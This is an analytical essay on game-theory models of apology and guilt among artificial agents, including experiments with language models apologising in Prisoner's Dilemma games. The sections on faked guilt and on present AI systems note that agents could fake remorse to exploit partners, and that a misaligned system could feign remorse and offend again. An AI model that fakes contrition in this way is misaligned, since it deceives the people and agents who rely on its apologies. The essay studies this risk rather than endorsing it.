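Ohtsubo and Higuchi's later study of imagined offences, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, found that costly apologies increased both perceived sincerity and forgiveness, whether the offence was accidental, ambiguous or malicious, but increased perceived sincerity more. Results from repeated games with real choices are less consistent. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe one experiment in which costly apologies worked better than free ones, and another in which free apologies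 worked and the amount paid made no significant difference.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite McCullough and colleagues' *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans* (2014) for the claim that a payment can also be too high. That study supports the general link between amends and forgiveness but gives little reason to believe in an upper limit. The experiments by Ohtsubo and his co-authors could not have found an upper limit, because they compared costly apologies with free ones.

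### Apologies between artificial agents

In the 2016 paper, Lenaerts and colleagues apply the model to software agents that deal with each other on behalf of their users. If such agents can make agreements but cannot apologise, their best strategy is to stop cooperating after one mistake, and users would constantly have to settle their agents' disputes. Lenaerts and colleagues therefore recommend that designers build in apology and forgiveness, and that apologising reduce the offender's payoff by more than behaving as agreed would.

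It is less clear what an agent would pay with. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest any measurable loss, such as a lower reputation with other agents or with the agent's own user. But the offender's loss of reputation does not compensate the victim, and the limits above assume that the victim receives the payment. If the victim received nothing, the single-round limit against fake acceptors would double, from c + 3ε/4 to 2c + 3ε/2. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out the seriousness of an offence and whether it was intentional.

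In November 2026, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, including Han, tested apologies between language models in *From Apology to Action*. They told pairs of agents how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. The study has 8,640 game records from four models. In 8,160 of them, apologising carried no penalty. In the other 480, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points.

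Free apologies did not reliably predict what happened next. After being told that they had defected against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised and then cooperated, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time, respectively. Mistral Large 3 often apologised when it was the victim. In all 30 such records with no earlier history, both agents then defected.

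The closest match to the 2015 model is the set of 120 records in which an agent had defected against a cooperator and could pay. All four models apologised every time:

| Model | Average payment, when made | Mutual cooperation after a paid apology | Mutual cooperation after an unpaid apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | one case only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
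| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Gemini's results look most like the model's prediction. Gemini cooperated after every apology, paid or not, but its partner usually cooperated only when Gemini had paid. Claude's results go against the prediction, and GPT-5.5 and Mistral made almost no unpaid apologies to compare with the paid ones. Mistral's failures came mainly from the victim, who cooperated in only one of 30 cases after a paid apology, while the agent that paid cooperated in 18. This cannot happen in the 2015 model, where a player who accepts an apology also resumes cooperation by assumption.

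Some of the failures may come from confusion about the game. Ufeoshi and colleagues found messages in which Claude and Mistral proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that was defection. In one case, Claude spent two points and recommended that option, and both agents then chose it.

The agents chose whether to pay and how much, so the results do not show that payment caused cooperation, even for Gemini. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and the experiment ended after one more move, too soon to show whether a repaired relationship lasts. The agents had also made no binding agreement, so one that refused to apologise owed nothing. In this respect, the experiment is closer to the 2013 version without commitments, in which apology did poorly, than to the 2015 model.

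## Guilt: a cost that agents impose on themselves

In the 2017 guilt model, an agent that has defected lowers its own payoff, but its partner receives nothing, unlike the victim in the apology model. Pereira and colleagues asked whether agents that punish themselves can survive among agents that do not.

Pereira and colleagues define guilt using three quantities. A counter, g, starts at zero and rises by one each time the agent does something it considers wrong, which in this model always means defecting. A threshold, G, sets how much wrongdoing the agent tolerates before it acts. The guilt cost, γ, is the payoff the agent gives up to lower the counter by one, through an apology or, if it cannot apologise, self-punishment. In the calculations, guilt takes effect once the counter passes G, so an agent with G = 0 incurs the cost after its first defection and an agent with an infinite threshold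 never does. The counter and threshold come from a design for battlefield robots by Ronald Arkin and a colleague, in which each wrongful use of lethal force raises a guilt score until the robot can no longer fire.

In this account, guilt is private, concerns a harmful act and prompts repair, whereas shame concerns a person's failings and depends on being caught. In the philosopher Richard Joyce's example, someone feels guilt for having told a lie and shame for being a liar. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira and colleagues leave shame aside because it involves reputation.

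### Five strategies

The main version of the model has only two thresholds, zero and infinity, and five strategies:

- C always cooperates and cannot feel guilt.
- D always defects and cannot feel guilt.
- CGC always cooperates and would feel guilty if it defected.
- DGD defects, pays the guilt cost and goes on defecting, paying again each time.
- DGC defects in the first round, pays the guilt cost once and then cooperates.

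CGC never defects, so it plays exactly like C and is just as easy to exploit. Foreseeing guilt therefore gives an agent no advantage here, although Pereira and colleagues cite theories in which people behave well because they foresee it. Any advantage from guilt has to come from DGC, the reformer.

### Guilt that ignores the partner

Pereira and colleagues compare two versions of the model. An agent with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever it defects, while an agent with social guilt feels guilty about defecting only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. The table gives total payoffs over ten rounds with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1.

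| Type of guilt | Partner | DGC earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-social | D | −10.1 | 0 |
| Non-social | DGC | 7.9 | 18 |
| Social | D | 0 | 0 |
| Social | DGC | 7.9 | 0 |

Non-social guilt fails because DGC, the strategy that reforms after feeling guilt, does so whatever its partner does. Against D, it incurs the guilt cost γ and then cooperates for nine rounds with an agent that never cooperates. D earns more than DGC whether its partner plays D or DGC, and would do so even if γ were zero. D also beats DGD, which defects just as often but incurs the guilt cost. In the simulations, the population consisted of D players essentially all the time, at every value of γ.

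### Guilt that depends on the partner

Social guilt removes D's advantage. A reformer that meets D feels no guilt because D shows none, so it keeps defecting and both earn nothing. In a game of Ω rounds, two reformers each lose γ in the first round and gain b − c in each of the other Ω − 1. The reformer is therefore risk-dominant over D if γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

DGD is harder to resist, because it shows guilt and so persuades the reformer to cooperate. From the second round on, the reformer pays c to cooperate while DGD defects and pays γ. Whichever of the two types they are facing, the rest of their payoffs are the same, so the reformer does better if γ > c. Together the conditions are

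c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the guilt cost γ must lie between 1 and 9. It must exceed the cost of cooperating, but by less than the value of future cooperation.

The rule for social guilt is circular when two reformers meet. Both defect in the first round, and each should then feel guilty only if the other does. The rule therefore allows either both or neither to feel guilt. The payoff matrix is based on both feeling it. If neither did, they would defect for the whole game.

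### Why reformers lead over a narrower range

At γ = 1.1, the population consisted of reformers 67% of the time and of D 30% of the time. At γ = 0.5, the share for D rose to 72%, because DGD displaced the reformers and was then displaced by D, which incurs no guilt cost. Pereira and colleagues report that reformers were the most common strategy for γ from roughly 1.0 to 1.5 when b/c = 2, and from 1.0 to 5.0 when b/c = 4. The formula allows γ values up to 9 and 27, respectively.

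A calculation from the 2017 paper's second payoff matrix explains the gap, though the paper itself does not. The formula covers the defecting rivals but not plain cooperators (C). C and DGC differ only in the first round, when DGC saves c by defecting and then incurs the guilt cost γ. Once γ exceeds c, C does better than DGC against both C and DGC opponents. Keeping DGD out requires a γ high enough to let C in, so no value of γ makes DGC risk-dominant over all its rivals.

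When γ is just above c, unconditional cooperators (C) replace reformers slowly. C's advantage is (γ − c)/Ω per round, or 0.01 points at γ = 1.1, where a lone cooperator takes over a population of reformers with probability 0.014, compared with 0.01 under neutral drift. At γ = 1.5 the probability is 0.047. Once everyone cooperates unconditionally, a lone defector takes over with probability 0.64. Listing CGC as a separate strategy doubles the rate at which unconditional cooperators replace reformers, because CGC is a second copy of C. Without CGC, the reformers' share at γ = 1.1 would rise from 67% to about 81%.

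In the long-run shares calculated from these payoffs, reformers lose their lead near γ = 1.35 when b/c = 2, close to the reported figure. When b/c = 4, they lose it near 1.6, far below the reported 5.0. A larger benefit helps reformers recover from D but doesn't change C's advantage over them, so the wider reported range is hard to reconcile with the published matrix. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han later described the same route from reformers to cooperators to defectors in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025).

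### Tolerating a few wrongs

If the threshold G is above zero, a reformer defects G + 1 times before it incurs the guilt cost and reforms. The guilt cost γ must then lie between c and (Ω − G − 1)(b − c). In the running example, the upper limit falls from 9 at G = 0 to 6 at G = 3 and 2 at G = 7. No guilt cost works at higher thresholds.

Pereira and colleagues found that reformers also thrive at a wide range of intermediate thresholds, where agents are less sensitive to guilt. The payoffs suggest this is because a reformer saves c in each of G + 1 rounds but loses γ only once, so plain cooperators overtake it only when γ exceeds (G + 1)c. At γ = 1.1, a threshold of 1 is enough to keep plain cooperators from overtaking. Reformers then make up the population nearly all the time and cooperate in eight rounds out of ten, for a cooperation level of about 80%, compared with 64% at G = 0. Raising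 the threshold further mostly delays cooperation, so Pereira and colleagues consider the best threshold to be the smallest one that brings reformers close to their highest frequency.

### Guilt in networks

Social guilt requires an agent to find out what its partner feels. In the 2017 model this has no cost, but in work first circulated in 2023, Cimpeanu and colleagues add a social cost, γₛ. They drop the redundant CGC strategy and put social and non-social versions of DGD and DGC in the same population as C and D.

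A social reformer pays γₛ once in a relationship where it reforms, but in every round against D. To be risk-dominant over D it now needs

γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

With b = 2, c = 1, ten rounds and γ just above 1, γₛ must stay below about 0.73. A non-social reformer avoids this cost and so beats the social one in direct competition, but D then beats the non-social reformer. When any agent can meet any other, non-social guilt does not survive, and social guilt spreads only if γₛ is small and does best when γ is close to c.

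Cimpeanu and colleagues then placed the agents on two networks, where each agent played with and imitated only its neighbours. The first was a square lattice of 900 agents with four neighbours each. The second was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents with four connections on average, in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. All six strategies started with equal shares, and each simulation ran for a million steps.

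On the lattice with b = 2 and γₛ at 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for γ from about 1 to 8, a far wider range than in the fully mixed population. With b = 4, plain cooperators dominated over much of the range, and social reformers were most common only when γ was high. Some non-social reformers survived at intermediate guilt costs once there was a social cost. On the scale-free network with b = 4, non-social reformers became common across all the guilt and social costs tested, and cooperation was higher than on the lattice.

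Clustering explains this, because a non-social reformer surrounded by cooperative neighbours earns most of its payoff from them, and a defector can exploit only the agents next to it. Plain cooperators gain the same protection, so their spread no longer lets D take over the whole population.

Networks can sustain some of this cooperation without guilt, and Cimpeanu and colleagues plot that baseline for the scale-free case. The settings also differ in how they score agents: the mixed population uses an agent's average payoff per partner, while the network simulations add up its payoffs from all neighbours. On the lattice, where each agent has four neighbours, a given lead per partner therefore counts four times as much when agents decide whom to copy.

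### Faked guilt

A reformer cooperates with any partner that shows guilt, so other agents can gain by faking it. Over ten rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, an agent that displayed guilt without losing any points and defected throughout would earn 18 points from a reformer, while the reformer would lose 9 + γ. Raising γ would not deter faking, because only honest agents would incur it. The 2017 model avoids the problem by assuming that DGD, which is insincere in that it never reforms, still incurs the full guilt cost every time.

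Pereira and his co-authors give two replies to the problem of faked guilt. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, suggests that agents could recognise guilt from signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact. *Guilt for Non-Humans* appeals to the handicap principle from biology, which holds that a signal is reliable when it is costly to send. But software has no face to show such signs, and the cost protects agents that sincerely reform only if faking guilt costs as much as feeling it. Pereira and colleagues concede that agents had better be able to spot fake emotions.

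In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) include agents who fake apologies in their model. Guilt-prone agents start by cooperating, apologise at a cost if they defect by accident, and forgive others who apologise. If a partner defects without apologising, guilt-prone agents defect for the rest of the game. Fakers always defect and apologise each time, and their apologies succeed with probability p. Guilt can help against fakers by making an honest apology hard to imitate, which lowers p, or by making every apology costly.

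These two defences can partly replace each other. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures, with 1% mistakes and an average of 20 rounds, and recorded how often guilt-prone agents took over. When fakes succeeded 95% of the time, guilt-prone agents did best with an apology cost of 0.4, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 2 per round. At 90%, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes were less convincing, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened honest agents and did little to distinguish them from fakes. This suggests that designers who can detect insincerity should keep the cost of guilt low, an option that the 2017 model cannot represent.

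Guilt looks difficult to detect in present AI systems. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock asks what would count as a verifiable cost for an AI other than money, and points out that a chatbot can apologize at almost no cost. A misaligned system could feign remorse and offend again. In language-model experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, apologies did not always match the next move, which partly supports this concern.

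Displays of emotion can also influence a partner when they carry no penalty for the agent showing them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), AI models played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners with virtual faces. Some partners showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while others showed the reverse. None of these displays carried a penalty. Across three older models and a human comparison group, cooperation averaged 55% with the first kind of partner and 44% with the second. The experiment does not separate the effect of regret from that of joy, and the partner's moves generally affected cooperation far more than its expressions did. Newer reasoning models relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and emotion affected them only under some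 conditions.

### No feelings and no mistakes

The models contain only moves and payoffs, so γ could equally stand for a fine that an agent imposes on itself. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept that evolutionary game theory cannot represent emotional states. They justify the word "guilt" by inferring that if a behaviour is advantageous, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, then guilt is advantageous too. They add that altruism does not require guilt, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The inference does not carry over to software agents, because there is no prior evidence that an emotion causes their behaviour. Cimpeanu makes a more limited claim about machines, telling Science News that the functional aspects of emotions might emerge in groups of AIs even if the conscious aspects do not.

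It is also doubtful that social guilt is guilt. It lapses when the partner shows no remorse, which makes it less private than the emotion Pereira and colleagues define. They defend this condition as common sense, using the example of war to argue that feeling guilty about harming someone makes sense only if that person is not trying to harm you. Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, objects that a different theory, which traces guilt to empathy, fails to distinguish guilt from shame. The 2017 model has a similar difficulty, because the same self-imposed cost could represent either emotion.

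A more practical limitation is that agents in the 2017 and 2025 models never defect by accident, so the reformer mostly repairs damage that it chose to do in the first round. If agents made mistakes, CGC would sometimes lose payoff to guilt and would no longer be identical to C. A reformer would also need a rule for a partner that slips once and shows no remorse. Without mistakes, cooperation hardly needs guilt, because tit-for-tat, which neither model includes, is enough to beat permanent defection. Guilt is more useful in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, where it lets basically cooperative agents recover from accidents.

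### What an engineer would have to build

*Guilt for Non-Humans* argues that guilt could help artificial agents by discouraging defection and, when they do defect, by prompting an apology. It proposes testing this in the 2015 apology model by giving each defecting strategy a guilty and a guiltless version. The guilty version would pay more when it apologised, and its partner would forgive it more readily. Pereira and colleagues predicted that this would make cooperation emerge faster. The 2017 paper tested a simpler kind of guilt, which gave the partner no benefit, and left combining guilt with apology for later. It advises designers that a capacity for guilt can make a system more cooperative, even though it looks like a handicap for the agent that has it.

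Putting this into practice would first require a record of wrongs, and someone would have to decide what to include. The model treats only defection as a wrong. In their later summary, Pereira and colleagues give the example of a mistake that breaks an earlier commitment. A system could log such a mistake if the commitment was explicit.

The agent would also need a cost that is real to it and visible to others, such as money or computing time. In the models, the cost works because it lowers the payoff that determines which strategies other agents copy, so a number stored in memory would have no effect by itself. Incurring the cost also doesn't make an agent change its behaviour. DGD incurs it in every round and never changes, so the engineer would have to program the change separately. Arkin's robot design is more direct and blocks the harmful action.

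Finally, the agent would have to check whether its partner shows guilt, the requirement Pereira and his co-authors stress most. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that if a partner defects and shows no guilt, the agent should feel none either, or should have its guilt relieved without losing payoff. Otherwise guiltless agents will exploit it. They add that designers should consider the network when deciding where to place guilt-capable agents, since clusters can protect even those that don't check their partners. An agent that follows their rule will keep defecting against an unrepentant partner, which may be acceptable when this affects only the two of them but is harder to defend when their defection harms other people.
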